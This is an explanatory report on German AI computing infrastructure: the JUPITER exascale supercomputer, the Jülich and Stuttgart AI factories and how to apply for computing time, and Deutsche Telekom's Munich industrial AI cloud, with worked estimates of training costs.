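# Germany's AI compute: JUPITER, the AI factories, the Munich industrial cloud and the gigafactory bids

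## JUPITER and how to judge the size of an AI computer

Germany is adding computing capacity for artificial intelligence (AI) in three ways. Public bodies own supercomputers, the largest of which is JUPITER in Jülich, a town west of Cologne. They run AI factories around these machines, centres that give companies and researchers computing time, advice and training. Deutsche Telekom rents out a commercial cloud in Munich that uses Nvidia chips. Industrial consortia are competing to build AI gigafactories, much larger data centres from which the EU and its member states will buy computing time. The tender for the gigafactories was still open in early December 2026. AI work runs on accelerators, chips for the arithmetic of AI models. In Germany's large systems, these are mostly graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia.

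Three national centres operate Germany's biggest public supercomputers: the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, the High-Performance Computing Center Stuttgart and the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Garching near Munich. Together they form the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing (GCS), which the federal research ministry funds with the three host states, North Rhine-Westphalia, Baden-Württemberg and Bavaria.

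The European partner is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a legal body through which the EU and participating countries pool money for supercomputers. By September 2025 it had procured 11 of them, including LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy, and was overseeing 13 AI factories, according to *JUPITER* (2025), its press release for the machine's inauguration. Its next large machine, Alice Recoque in France, should arrive in 2027. EuroHPC's mission now extends to gigafactories, so it also runs the tender for them.

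A public supercomputer and a commercial AI data centre can be hard to compare, even when they contain the same chips, because they are used differently and their operators publish different figures. Research groups apply for time on JUPITER through calls, and many use it for climate or physics simulations that have little to do with AI. A commercial operator sells capacity to customers or keeps it for its own models, and much of the work is inference, which means running finished models for users. Research centres report their score on a scientific benchmark, which the TOP500 list uses twice a year to rank supercomputers. AI companies tend to quote numbers of chips or megawatts and mostly stay off the list, although Microsoft's Eagle was fifth in November 2025.

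### Ownership, cost and construction

EuroHPC owns JUPITER outright and paid for half of it. The federal research ministry and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia each contributed a quarter through GCS (insideHPC, *Ceremony Marks Launch of the Exascale Supercomputer JUPITER*, 2025). The total investment was 500 million euros, so EuroHPC paid 250 million and the two German funders paid 125 million each. According to ParTec, one of the two builders, the total covers operation as well as purchase, so the hardware alone cost less.

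The German company ParTec built the machine in a consortium with the French manufacturer Eviden, now listed in the TOP500 as Bull. Jülich ordered a modular data centre of 50 container modules from Eviden instead of putting up a conventional computer hall. According to Jülich's slides in RIKEN's *FugakuNEXT 11th ApplicationSeminar* (2025), EuroHPC chose Jülich as host in June 2022, the parties signed the contract in October 2023, a first small test system called JEDI followed in May 2024, and early users started work that October.

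Chancellor Friedrich Merz and the European commissioner Ekaterina Zaharieva inaugurated JUPITER on 5 September 2025 as Europe's first exascale computer. Exascale means at least one quintillion (10^18) calculations a second, or one exaflop, at the 64-bit precision of scientific computing. JUPITER had reached 0.793 exaflops in June 2025, and TOP500 did not list it at 1.000 until after the ceremony, in *November 2025* (2025). That made it the fourth exascale system in the ranking and the first outside the United States.

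JUPITER ranked fifth on the TOP500 list in November 2026. Its score had not changed, but LineShine, a Chinese system in Shenzhen, had entered the list in June at 2.198 exaflops and taken first place (TOP500, 2026). The American machines El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora rank between them. Aurora's score is barely one per cent higher than JUPITER's.

The benchmark run drew 15.8 megawatts, according to TOP500's *JUPITER Booster* entry. Dividing speed by power gives 63.3 billion calculations a second for each watt. heise online's *Forschungszentrum Jülich celebrates Europe's first Exaflops Supercomputer* lists 60.9 billion for El Capitan, 55.0 billion for Frontier and 26.2 billion for Aurora. In November 2026, Jülich still called JUPITER the most energy-efficient exascale computer.

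Part of that efficiency comes from limiting the chips' power. Nvidia designed the GH200, the chip in JUPITER, for roughly 900 to 1,000 watts, but Jülich caps it at about 680, according to *Cross-Layer Energy Analysis of Multimodal Training on Grace Hopper Superchips* (2026). At 680 watts each, some 23,500 chips draw 16 megawatts, close to the benchmark figure and just under Jülich's 17-megawatt limit for the run. HotHardware's *Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer JUPITER Goes Live With 24,000 NVIDIA Chips* gives a draw of 11 megawatts without specifying the load, which would fit everyday operation better than a run that pushes every chip hard. Over a year, JUPITER would use about 96 gigawatt-hours at 11 megawatts and 138 at the benchmark figure. Warm water carries the heat away, and the plan is to use it to heat buildings on the Jülich campus.

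### The GPU part and the CPU part

Nearly everything written about JUPITER's speed concerns one of its two parts, the Booster. It has 5,884 nodes (individual computers in the network) with four GH200 chips each, or 23,536 chips in all. These figures come from *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* by Kieckhefen, Gutiérrez Hermosillo Muriedas and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Jülich staff. Jülich rounds the node count to 6,000 in its slides, and EuroHPC rounds the chip count to 24,000.

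The TOP500 entry provides a check on the number of GH200 chips. It lists 4,801,344 cores, and each GH200 counts as 204 of them (72 in its conventional processor and 132 computing units in its GPU), which gives exactly 23,536 chips. Users may have access to fewer. Kieckhefen and colleagues could use about 5,200 nodes, or 88 per cent of the total, while the final build-up continued.

A GH200 combines a conventional processor (CPU) called Grace with a GPU from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which also includes the H100. The link between them moves up to 900 gigabytes a second. The CPU and GPU can read the same memory, which helps with models and data sets too large for the GPU's own memory. Each node has four network connections, one for each GH200. JUPITER also has 29 petabytes of flash storage, 310 petabytes of hard disks and 370 petabytes of tape.

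The second part, the Cluster, is for programs that run poorly on GPUs. Jülich's design has about 1,300 nodes, each with two Rhea1 processors from the French company SiPearl. Rhea1 is the European chip in a machine that otherwise depends on American ones, and it has been delayed. Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on supercomputers, described both parts as due for installation in 2024. By the inauguration, the Cluster was expected in 2026–2027, according to the news aggregator Particle News, and JUPITER's TOP500 entry of November 2026 still covers only the Booster. Jülich retired an older system, the JUWELS Cluster, on 5 November 2026.

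The delay hardly matters for AI, because the Cluster should add only a little over 5 petaflops, half a per cent of the Booster's measured speed. The Cluster matters for simulation codes that need a lot of memory for each calculation, and for Europe's attempt to have its own processor.

### Why one machine has several speeds

Published speeds for JUPITER run from 1 to 80 exaflops. All of them can be correct, because they refer to different kinds of arithmetic.

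A computer that stores a number in 64 bits keeps about 16 significant decimal digits. Climate and fluid simulations need this precision because each step builds on the last, and small rounding errors can grow over millions of steps. The TOP500 benchmark, High Performance Linpack, therefore uses 64-bit numbers. It solves a single system of linear equations, with 22.5 million unknowns in JUPITER's case.

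Neural networks can work with much less precise numbers. Training them involves many small, noisy corrections, and rounding adds only a little more noise, so developers use 16-bit numbers for most of the work and increasingly 8-bit ones. Shorter numbers take up less memory and move faster, and a chip can hold many more circuits for multiplying them. Nvidia's recent GPUs can also double their nominal speed on sparse matrices, tables of numbers in which half the entries are zero in a regular pattern, by skipping the zeros. Most training runs do not have such a pattern, so they gain nothing from this feature.

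| Figure for the Booster | Exaflops | Arithmetic | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOP500 benchmark | 1.000 | 64-bit | measured |
| Theoretical maximum | 1.226 | 64-bit | rated |
| Weather model of Kieckhefen and colleagues, on 20,480 chips | 3.96 | lower precision | measured, at peak |
| AI maximum at about 10^15 operations a second per chip | about 23.5 | 16-bit | calculated |
| AI maximum | over 40 | 8-bit | rated |
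| AI maximum with sparse matrices | up to 80 | 8-bit | rated |

The gap between rated and measured speed is far wider for AI than for the Linpack benchmark, which reached 82 per cent of the theoretical maximum. The weather model is a real program that spends time moving data between chips, and it reached 3.96 exaflops on hardware with a nominal 16-bit speed of about 20 exaflops. Anyone comparing two machines should first check that both figures use the same number of bits and that neither includes the doubling for sparse matrices.

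Counting chips avoids the problem of precision, but a chip from 2026 does several times the work of one from 2022. The H100-equivalent accounts for this by expressing any set of accelerators as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same performance. EuroHPC JU uses the unit in its *Call for Tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), but stresses that it is only a yardstick and that bidders should install the newest chips they can get. In the same document, it estimates JUPITER at around 24,000 H100-equivalents and asks for at least 75,000 from a gigafactory, roughly three times as many.

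That estimate amounts to one H100-equivalent for each GH200, rounded up. It is reasonable because the GPU inside is of the same generation, but it is probably a little generous. Under Jülich's default settings, the CPU may take 100 of the 680 watts, which leaves about 580 for the GPU and its memory, compared with 700 for an H100 in a standard server.

Any conversion also depends on the task. *Large-Scale Quantum Circuit Simulation on an Exascale System for QPU Benchmarking* (2026) gives an example from outside AI. On a 40-qubit problem, 128 of JUPITER's GPUs took 1.39 hours, and 256 older A100s in Jülich's JUWELS Booster took 1.38. Each new chip thus replaced two old ones, rather than the three that their rated 16-bit speeds would suggest. H100-equivalents also leave out the network between the chips, which determines whether thousands of them can work on a single model.

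### How long a large training run would take

The following calculation is an illustration, not an actual run on JUPITER. Suppose a company wants to train a language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, takes two of these, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about four more.

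6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

A GH200 has a theoretical peak of about 10^15 16-bit operations a second. At 40 per cent efficiency, which a well-tuned language model can reach, all 23,536 chips together perform 9.4 × 10^18 operations a second. At that rate, the run takes about 670,000 seconds, or just under eight days.

A single user would not normally get the whole machine for eight days. On a tenth of it, the same run takes eleven weeks. Either way, the run uses about 4.4 million chip-hours, which is the most useful figure when applying for computing time or getting a quote from a cloud provider.

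The result depends heavily on the assumed efficiency. Meta reported that training its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model of 2024, on about this much data, took 6.4 million H100-hours. At that rate, training the language model would take eleven days on the whole of JUPITER. The weather model of Kieckhefen and colleagues reached about 190 trillion operations a second per chip, or 19 per cent of the nominal speed. At that pace, the language model would take sixteen days, or more than five months on a tenth of the machine. Weather models are harder to spread over many chips because each input is several hundred megabytes, so sixteen days is pessimistic for a language model. All these estimates leave out failed nodes, restarts and the smaller experiments that come before any large run.

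### What JUPITER has run so far

More than 30 projects tried out JUPITER before its inauguration, in an early-access programme that covered chemistry, physics, earth-system modelling, engineering and large-scale AI.

The best-documented AI model is BEAST, the weather model mentioned earlier, which researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology developed with Jülich, the Finnish centre CSC and Nvidia. Most AI weather models learn one fixed value for each parameter, but BEAST learns a probability distribution, draws many sets of values from it and makes a forecast with each. Where the forecasts diverge, a lack of data leaves the prediction uncertain, as is typical for rare events such as extreme storms. This method takes much more computing because each additional draw requires another pass through the model.

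The team reached its peak of 3.96 exaflops with a version of 2.4 billion parameters on 5,120 nodes. For the full training, it used 384 nodes, less than 7 per cent of the Booster, to train a smaller version with 700 million parameters on 40 years of weather data. Kieckhefen and colleagues report that the smaller version's accuracy is competitive with the best probabilistic AI models and with conventional forecasting, and that it generates large sets of forecasts three to four times faster than the previous best AI model. The record speed shows how fast the machine can run, but the team trained the finished model on a share of it that other projects could plausibly get too.

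Brain researchers at Jülich are also building an AI agent to let scientists ask questions about brain data in ordinary language. It uses open language models, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3 with 120 billion parameters. ITHome's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like*, a repost of an Nvidia article from June 2026, describes the agent as the team's next step rather than a finished tool.

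Simulation has brought the most recognition. insideHPC's *At SC25, 26-Member Team Wins ACM Gordon Bell Prize* (2025) reported that a team including five Jülich researchers won the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize for Climate Modelling. The Association for Computing Machinery awards the Gordon Bell prizes each year for outstanding work on supercomputers. The team had adapted ICON, a model of the whole Earth system, to run at a resolution of about a kilometre. In the quantum study, JUPITER simulated a 46-qubit quantum computer on 8,192 GPUs. Each additional qubit doubles the memory needed, so even an exascale machine soon runs out of memory.

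Two more projects that ran on JUPITER were nominated for 2026 Gordon Bell awards, one for the main prize and one for the climate prize, according to Jülich Supercomputing Centre's *JSC Involved in two “Gordon Bell Prize” Nominations* (2026). Swayne (2026) reported in *10-Member Team Drawn from Chinese Institutions Wins 2026 Gordon Bell Prize* that a ten-member team from Chinese institutions won the main prize.

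### JUPITER beside other machines

No other public computer in Germany rivals JUPITER yet. The computing centre in Stuttgart has ordered a machine called Herder and the one in Garching has ordered Blue Lion, both from the American manufacturer Hewlett Packard Enterprise, to succeed their present machines. When the centres announced them in 2023 and 2024, they planned to start both in 2027. Blue Lion is to use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, which are two generations newer than JUPITER's.

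JUPITER looks smaller when compared with the AI industry's clusters. The TOP500 is little help in this comparison because the largest AI sites are not on the list. When Jülich ordered JUPITER, it was about the size of a leading company's training cluster. Lockwood compared it with the clusters of 24,000 H100 chips that Meta was using at the time. But in 2024, a year before the ceremony in Jülich, Elon Musk's company xAI started up 100,000 H100s in Memphis, four times JUPITER's capacity.

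Since then American developers have turned to campuses with a power supply of a gigawatt or more. One gigawatt is about 63 times what JUPITER drew during its benchmark. That ratio is only a rough measure of the gap in computing capacity. It overstates the gap because a campus figure includes cooling and other overheads that the benchmark figure leaves out, and understates it because newer chips do more AI arithmetic per watt. Even with a generous margin for error, JUPITER has only a few per cent of the capacity of a one-gigawatt campus. A gigafactory at the 75,000 minimum would have perhaps three times JUPITER's capacity, still well under a tenth of the campus's.

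## Getting computing time from the AI factories in Jülich and Stuttgart

Many companies that could use a small part of a machine like JUPITER have never worked on a supercomputer. AI factories exist to help these companies. Their staff help users choose a model, prepare data, adapt software and estimate how much computing time a project needs. They also run training courses, and the application is shorter than for the research programmes. Computing time is free for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which under EU rules have fewer than 250 employees and limited turnover.

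AI factories became part of EuroHPC's mission in July 2024, when an amended EU regulation took effect, according to EuroHPC JU (2024). The call for host centres opened that September with close to a billion euros from two EU programmes, Digital Europe and Horizon Europe, EUbusiness reported. National and regional governments also contribute. By June 2026, the network had 19 factories and 13 "antennas", local contact points in countries such as Belgium, Ireland and Switzerland. EU Space (2026) put the total funding mobilised at 2.6 billion euros and counted 15 new supercomputers and one major upgrade.

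Germany has two of the AI factories. Stuttgart's is getting a new computer, while Jülich's adds services and a separate inference system to JUPITER.

### The JUPITER AI Factory

The JUPITER AI Factory (JAIF) started on 1 November 2025, according to Fraunhofer FIT's *JUPITER AI Factory*, and its grant runs until the end of October 2028. The Jülich Supercomputing Centre leads it. The other main partners are RWTH Aachen University's Center for Artificial Intelligence, the Fraunhofer institutes IAIS and FIT, and the Hessian research centre hessian.AI. JARA's *Europe's AI Booster* puts the project's funding at about 55 million euros. The money comes from the EU through EuroHPC, the federal research ministry and the states of North Rhine-Westphalia and Hesse.

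JAIF's services cover an AI project from first idea to finished product. EuroHPC JU lists feasibility studies, help with finding and labelling data, a catalogue of pre-trained models, and support for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data). Specialists help users spread a program over many GPUs or reduce the memory it needs. Later, JAIF can help compress the model for smaller hardware, compare it with competitors, monitor it in use and check whether it complies with the law. EuroHPC JU's list has no starting date for these services, so applicants may need to ask which ones are already available.

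JAIF has a separate cloud platform for inference, called JARVIS. According to Fraunhofer's *Europe's AI Booster*, JARVIS will also support inference-time scaling, in which a model uses extra computation on a hard problem and compares several possible solutions.

In October 2026, JAIF began a collaboration with Inception, Nvidia's support programme for startups, which provides developer tools, training and contacts with investors. Startups can now reach JAIF through the Inception portal, according to Fraunhofer FIT's *JUPITER AI Factory Collaborates with NVIDIA to Support Startups and SMEs* (2026). They can still apply to use JUPITER through JAIF's own channels without joining Inception. Nvidia will also contribute courses, mentoring and hackathons, which are open to researchers as well. JAIF calls its services vendor-neutral, but software tuned on JUPITER with Nvidia's help will run best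 on Nvidia chips.

### HammerHAI

EuroHPC chose HammerHAI as Germany's first AI factory in December 2024, and it opened in April 2025. The name stands for Hybrid and Advanced Machine Learning Platform for Manufacturing, Engineering, and Research. The High-Performance Computing Center Stuttgart (HLRS) coordinates it with the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Garching, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, the Göttingen computing centre GWDG and SICOS BW, which helps companies in Baden-Württemberg use supercomputers. HammerHAI focuses on industry, especially engineering, manufacturing, cars and mobility.

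Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) won the contract for HammerHAI's own computer in March 2026, eleven months after the tender opened. The budget for purchase, delivery, installation and maintenance is 55 million euros, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). EuroHPC pays half, and the federal research ministry and Baden-Württemberg pay the rest. The sum is the same as JAIF's, but it covers only the machine. Bavaria and Lower Saxony also help fund the wider HammerHAI project.

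HammerHAI's machine has 215 nodes with four Nvidia B200 GPUs each, or 860 GPUs. HLRS's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL4 by HPE (HammerHAI)* gives a peak of 15 exaflops for AI inference. That is about 17 petaflops per GPU, which a B200 can reach only with 4-bit numbers and sparse matrices. In 16-bit training without sparsity, a B200 is a little more than twice as fast as an H100, so the machine is equivalent to around 2,000 H100s, about a twelfth of JUPITER. Each GPU has 186 gigabytes of fast memory, nearly twice as much as each of JUPITER's, so a large model fits on fewer of them. Nine small inference accelerators from the Dutch company Axelera AI should follow in 2027.

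HPE was due to deliver the machine in the second quarter of 2026, and HLRS planned to start it in the second half of the year. By early December there was no clear sign that it was running. HLRS promoted the AI factory at the SC26 supercomputing conference in November, but its programme for the event (HLRS, 2026) does not mention a machine in operation. In the meantime, HammerHAI offers courses, advice, a service for using large language models and test access to its partners' existing computers. Its experts also help companies prepare their data and software for the new system.

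### Who can apply, and for how much

EuroHPC handles applications for its share of the machines through a central portal. A company based anywhere in Europe can request any participating computer, so a startup in Stuttgart may use JUPITER or a machine in Italy.

The industrial calls accept only companies, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*. Universities, research institutes and public authorities use a separate call, AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects, which is also open to companies in an EU-funded research project. German applicants meet the geographical condition for both. The list of eligible countries also includes Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom, but EuroHPC drew it up for computers acquired before 2020, so applicants from outside the EU should check the rules for JUPITER.

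The three industrial modes differ mainly in size. Playground is for newcomers who want to test a model or check whether their software works. Fast Lane is for users who already know high-performance computing (HPC), and Large Scale is for big training projects. Grants are in GPU-hours (one GPU for one hour). The sizes below come from *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025), a presentation by the Czech supercomputing centre IT4Innovations, and the decision times for the industrial modes come from EuroHPC's calls.

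| Mode | Size of grant | Duration | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 5,000 GPU-hours | 1, 2 or 3 months | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | 10,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours | 1, 2 or 3 months | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | 50,000 to 2.4 million GPU-hours | 3, 6 or 12 months | 10 working days after a cut-off |
| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours | 6 months | about 1 month after a cut-off |
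| Regular (research) | 25,000 to 220,000 node-hours on JUPITER | 12 months | about 4 months after a cut-off |

A node-hour on JUPITER equals four GPU-hours, so the largest Regular grant there is worth 880,000 GPU-hours.

For Playground, the company fills in a short form explaining why its project suits the call, and chooses one computer. EuroHPC handles applications in the order they arrive and checks only whether the applicant is eligible and the project technically feasible, according to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025). Fast Lane works the same way, but EuroHPC expects applicants to have more experience. It promises them expert support from the factory they select, according to EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*.

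Large Scale is competitive. Experts judge each proposal on innovation and impact, and there are two cut-off dates a month. The next are 15 December 2026 and 4 January 2027, according to Granted, a database of funding calls. Applicants also face a monthly limit on each computer. On MareNostrum 5 in Spain it is 339,000 GPU-hours, so a grant of 2.4 million hours would take at least seven months to use up. Training a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch, the example in the previous section, needs 4.4 million GPU-hours, which would take thirteen months at the Spanish limit, one month more than the longest grant allows.

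Applications from startups with an award from the European Innovation Council's Accelerator get priority and pass without further evaluation, according to a presentation by the AI, Data and Robotics Association (Adra, 2025). The Accelerator is an EU scheme that finances young technology companies.

### What is free and what users owe in return

According to EuroHPC's FAQs, all computing time awarded through its calls is free. Adra's slides mention free industrial access only for AI SMEs, including startups, and only for innovation purposes. Granted says other industrial users pay for what they use, so a large manufacturer should ask about prices before planning a project. In Stuttgart, HLRS also works with HWW GmbH and SICOS BW to serve large companies and SMEs.

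EuroHPC awards free computing time but no money, so the company still has to pay its own staff and acquire its own data. The commercial value of 50,000 GPU-hours is about 150,000 dollars, or three dollars an hour, according to an estimate by Granted.

In return, users agree to acknowledge the computer in related publications, contribute to events where EuroHPC presents results, and submit a report when the grant ends. Large Scale users also file a progress report. A startup that wants to keep its methods secret should check the report template before applying to see how much it would have to disclose.

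Industrial users can together receive up to 30 per cent of EuroHPC's share of computing time, according to Adra. If EuroHPC controls half of JUPITER, in line with what it paid, and applies the limit to each machine separately, industry could get up to 15 per cent of JUPITER's computing time. That would be about 31 million GPU-hours a year if every GPU ran constantly, enough for some 600 of the largest Fast Lane grants. Maintenance and breakdowns would reduce the available hours.

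### The scientific route

The German half of JUPITER's time goes mainly to research. Twice a year, GCS, the alliance of the three national centres, invites scientists at German universities and public research institutes to propose large projects. Reviewers from the same field judge the scientific case, and technical staff check whether the program can make good use of the machine. The time is free, and GCS expects researchers to publish their results.

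EuroHPC's own research calls work in a similar way. According to IT4Innovations, peer review takes four months for Regular access and six for Extreme Scale, which offers up to three million node-hours for a year. Reviewers want to know how the project goes beyond existing work, whether the software is ready for so many processors, and which scientific milestones justify the hours. Companies can also apply for Extreme Scale. Its machines include JUPITER, and the last application deadline of 2026 was 19 October, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale Access call*.

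AI for Science is the faster option for researchers because decisions come about a month after each cut-off. The last cut-off of 2026 is 11 December (EuroHPC JU, 2025). University groups with smaller projects can apply to NHR, a separate alliance of German university computing centres. The lead applicant to NHR needs a doctorate and a post at a recognised German university (NHR, *HPC Access*), but others can take part in the project.

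### A worked case: a startup of ten people

Suppose a German startup with ten employees makes software for machine builders. It wants to fine-tune an open language model with 70 billion parameters on repair manuals and service reports, which come to a billion tokens. It plans to go through the data three times. The rule of thumb from the previous section, six operations per parameter for each token, gives the amount of computation:

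6 × (70 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^9) = 1.26 × 10^21 operations

A team without much experience might get 20 per cent of a JUPITER chip's nominal 16-bit speed, or 2 × 10^14 operations a second. At that speed, one run would take about 1,750 GPU-hours. A Playground grant of 5,000 GPU-hours would cover two full runs and some tests. With a model of 8 billion parameters, each run would take about 200 GPU-hours, and the whole project might fit into Playground.

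Memory determines how many GPUs the startup needs at once. Standard training keeps about 16 bytes for every parameter: the parameter itself, its correction and the running averages used in training. For 70 billion parameters that is 1.1 terabytes, not counting the data. Each JUPITER GPU has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so the model needs at least 12 GPUs. Four nodes, with 16 GPUs in total, would leave some room. On HammerHAI's machine, two nodes would be enough. The startup could also use LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. This fits on a single JUPITER node and saves about a third of the computation.

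HammerHAI is better suited to advise the startup because it specialises in manufacturing. Its own computer may not be ready, though, so the startup should apply for Playground time on JUPITER if the call lists that machine as available. The startup would use the first grant to measure the real speed of its program and find mistakes in its data.

The startup could then apply for Fast Lane. Ten full runs with different settings take 17,500 GPU-hours, and adding 50% for tests and failed jobs brings the total to about 26,000. A request for 30,000 would be reasonable. By Granted's estimate, that time would be worth about 90,000 dollars. To use it all within three months, the startup would have to run 14 GPUs around the clock, so it should have its data ready before the grant begins.

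Several things could get the application refused:

- The company is not eligible. The founders may still be a university group without a registered company, for example. A startup that belongs to a large corporation may also not count as an SME, because EU rules add the parent's staff and turnover to its own, and it could then lose free access.
- The software does not suit the machine. JUPITER's conventional processors use the Arm design, so programs compiled only for Intel or AMD processors will not run without changes.
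- The startup asks for two computers in one application, or for more than the mode allows.
- It wants to run a service for paying customers. Free time is for innovation, and a request to host a finished product would be hard to justify.
- The chosen machine is full. Granted's copy of the Large Scale call lists MareNostrum 5 and the GPU part of LUMI in Finland as closed to new allocations because of exceptionally high demand.

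### Experience so far and the limits of public machines

The closed machines in Spain and Finland are the clearest evidence that companies and researchers want this computing time. Figures for the two German factories are harder to find. Capacity's *Germany's new supercomputer comes online to supercharge European AI research* reported that the startup Seedbox.ai has used HLRS's supercomputer Hunter to train language models. JAIF invited startups to take a survey in September 2026, according to Jülich Supercomputing Centre's *JAIF News* (2026).

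Companies that are used to commercial clouds often object to the batch queue. On most supercomputers, a user submits a job with a list of the nodes it needs, and a scheduler starts it when they are free. This keeps an expensive machine busy, but the user cannot know exactly when the job will run. Centres also tend to limit a single job to about a day. The startup's fine-tuning run would take four and a half days on 16 GPUs, so it would have to save its progress and resume several times. To address this, HammerHAI combines the usual scheduler, Slurm, with Kubernetes, which commercial clouds use to start and move programs as demand changes. HLRS expects this to help companies move programs over from their own servers or a cloud.

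A second objection is that applications resemble research proposals. EuroHPC's 2025 announcement of new factories promised a faster and simpler process (EuroHPC JU, 2025). It has largely resolved the objection for small projects, which now go through a two-day check without competitive selection instead of four months of peer review. Large Scale applicants must still make a case for innovation and impact, which takes more work than ordering servers with a credit card.

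The AI factories are least suited to continuous commercial services. A customer chatbot has to run around the clock, all year, while Playground and Fast Lane grants last three months at most. Companies can test inference on public systems through JARVIS and HammerHAI's language-model service, but free computing time must still serve innovation. Once a startup has paying customers, it will need its own hardware or rented capacity, such as Deutsche Telekom's cloud in Munich.

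## Renting capacity in the Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia cloud in Munich

Deutsche Telekom sells its computing capacity in Munich as the Industrial AI Cloud. Customers pay for computing time, so they do not have to show that their projects are innovative, and they may run finished products as well as experiments.

### From announcement to opening

Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia announced the project in June 2025 and promised European manufacturers 10,000 GPUs by 2026 at the latest. That November, they presented it in Berlin as a €1 billion partnership that also included the German software company SAP. Telekom was also interested in an EU gigafactory, but it built the Munich site independently of that programme, according to Schindera's *AI sovereignty for Germany and Europe*.

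The site is in the Tucherpark, a 1960s business district beside the Englischer Garten. Telekom and the data centre company Polarise gutted an old Hypovereinsbank data centre there and refitted it in about six months. Reusing the building saved them the long process of planning and constructing a new one. The data centre goes down more than five floors next to the Eisbach stream, and a weir diverts water from the stream for cooling. Telekom says that all the electricity comes from renewable sources and that waste heat will eventually warm the whole district.

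Telekom opened the cloud on 4 February 2026. The first customers had already rented servers, but the four computer rooms were far from complete, according to heise online's *Telekom data center to boost German AI performance by half*.

The partners put up the billion euros without public money, according to eMove360's *Industrial AI Cloud by Deutsche Telekom and NVIDIA* (2026). Their announcements do not break the sum down by company or purpose.

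### The chips and their speed

The first stage has nearly 10,000 GPUs of two kinds, according to Kühn in *Germany's first AI factory for industry officially goes into operation in Munich*. The B200, also the main chip in HammerHAI's new computer, is for training and running large models. The RTX PRO 6000 is a smaller card that can also produce graphics, which makes it useful for simulating factories and robots. Telekom has not published how many of each it has installed. The site also has about 20 petabytes of storage.

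Telekom says the site has up to 0.5 exaflops of computing power but does not state the numerical precision. That works out to 50 trillion operations a second for each of the 10,000 chips, about 2 per cent of what a B200 can do in 16-bit arithmetic. The figure therefore cannot describe the site's AI speed or be used to compare it with JUPITER.

Telekom also claimed that 0.5 exaflops would let all 450 million EU citizens use a chatbot at the same time. Each person would get about 1.1 billion operations per second. Even a small model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 billion operations to produce a token, so each user would wait about 14 seconds for each token.

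Telekom's estimates of how much the site adds to Germany's AI computing power also vary. It usually says 50 per cent, which heise online relates to the capacity customers can book. On an earnings call in February, Deutsche Telekom (2026) told investors the figure was 15 per cent.

### The expansion of November 2026

Telekom announced on 9 November 2026 that it would double the number of chips, raise the site's power to 20 megawatts and invest just under 250 million euros. The new chips are B300s, the successor to the B200. According to Bernhard's *Ausverkauft*, Telekom did not say how many it will add or when they will arrive. The Bayerische Staatszeitung reported that Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said the site would later also use chips from Sparxity, a startup in Dresden.

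Telekom has not explained why doubling the chips costs only a quarter of what the first stage did. The expansion is probably cheaper partly because the building work is done. At the opening, heise online estimated the site's supply and cooling capacity at 15 to 20 megawatts, close to the figure for the expanded site. If that estimate is right, the first billion paid for most of the electrical and cooling equipment that the new chips will use. The two sums may also cover different things, since the billion came from all the partners and the 250 million is Telekom's own investment.

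Even so, the new money is unlikely to buy 10,000 B300s. It would come to 25,000 euros per chip, or 200,000 euros per eight-chip server, and such servers usually cost several hundred thousand euros. Each server also draws about 14 kilowatts at full load, so 10,000 B300s would need about 17.5 megawatts, leaving almost no power for the first stage.

More plausibly, Telekom is doubling only the larger chips. Suppose the first stage has 4,000 B200s and 6,000 RTX cards, and Telekom adds 4,000 B300s. The servers would then draw about 19 megawatts, and each new chip would cost some 60,000 euros, including its share of the server. Both figures are realistic, although the split is a guess. In 16-bit arithmetic, a B200 or B300 is a little over twice as fast as an H100, and an RTX card is about half as fast. The first stage would therefore equal around 12,000 H100s, half of JUPITER's capacity, and the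 expanded site would equal about 21,000.

### What customers do with it

Most of the industrial work is simulation. Engineers build a digital twin, a virtual copy of a product or factory, and test changes on it before they make anything. Siemens has put its Simcenter simulation software on the cloud, where GPUs shorten the calculations, and also offers it to smaller companies. PhysicsX, a British company, uses AI to speed up the design of parts.

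The most specific result comes from Daimler Truck. Ferri Abolhassan, head of Telekom's IT subsidiary T-Systems, said testing new vehicle functions there now takes less than a day instead of seven. He did not describe the tests or the computers Daimler Truck used before, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the Munich chips rather than better software.

Agile Robots, a Munich company, makes robots for assembly and polishing in car and electronics factories. It develops its AI models on the cloud. Robots can practise a movement many times in simulation, which avoids damage and is cheaper than practising on a real production line. Telekom also planned to have the company's robots install server racks and lay cable in the data centre.

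Other users include the chemical park operator Currenta, the robot software company Wandelbots and Noxtua, which develops AI for lawyers. The American AI search company Perplexity planned to use machines in Munich to answer questions from German users.

### Soofi

Soofi, short for Sovereign Open-Source Foundation Models, is a German research project to build an open language model that companies and public bodies can adapt. It plans a model with around 100 billion parameters that focuses on European languages and is trained and run entirely within Europe. Seven research institutions and two startups are working on it with the German AI Association.

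The federal economics ministry funds Soofi, one of the data centre's first large customers. Leibniz University Hannover placed the contract for Soofi's computing with Telekom, which had won an international tender. Private companies may have paid for the data centre, but Soofi spends public money there.

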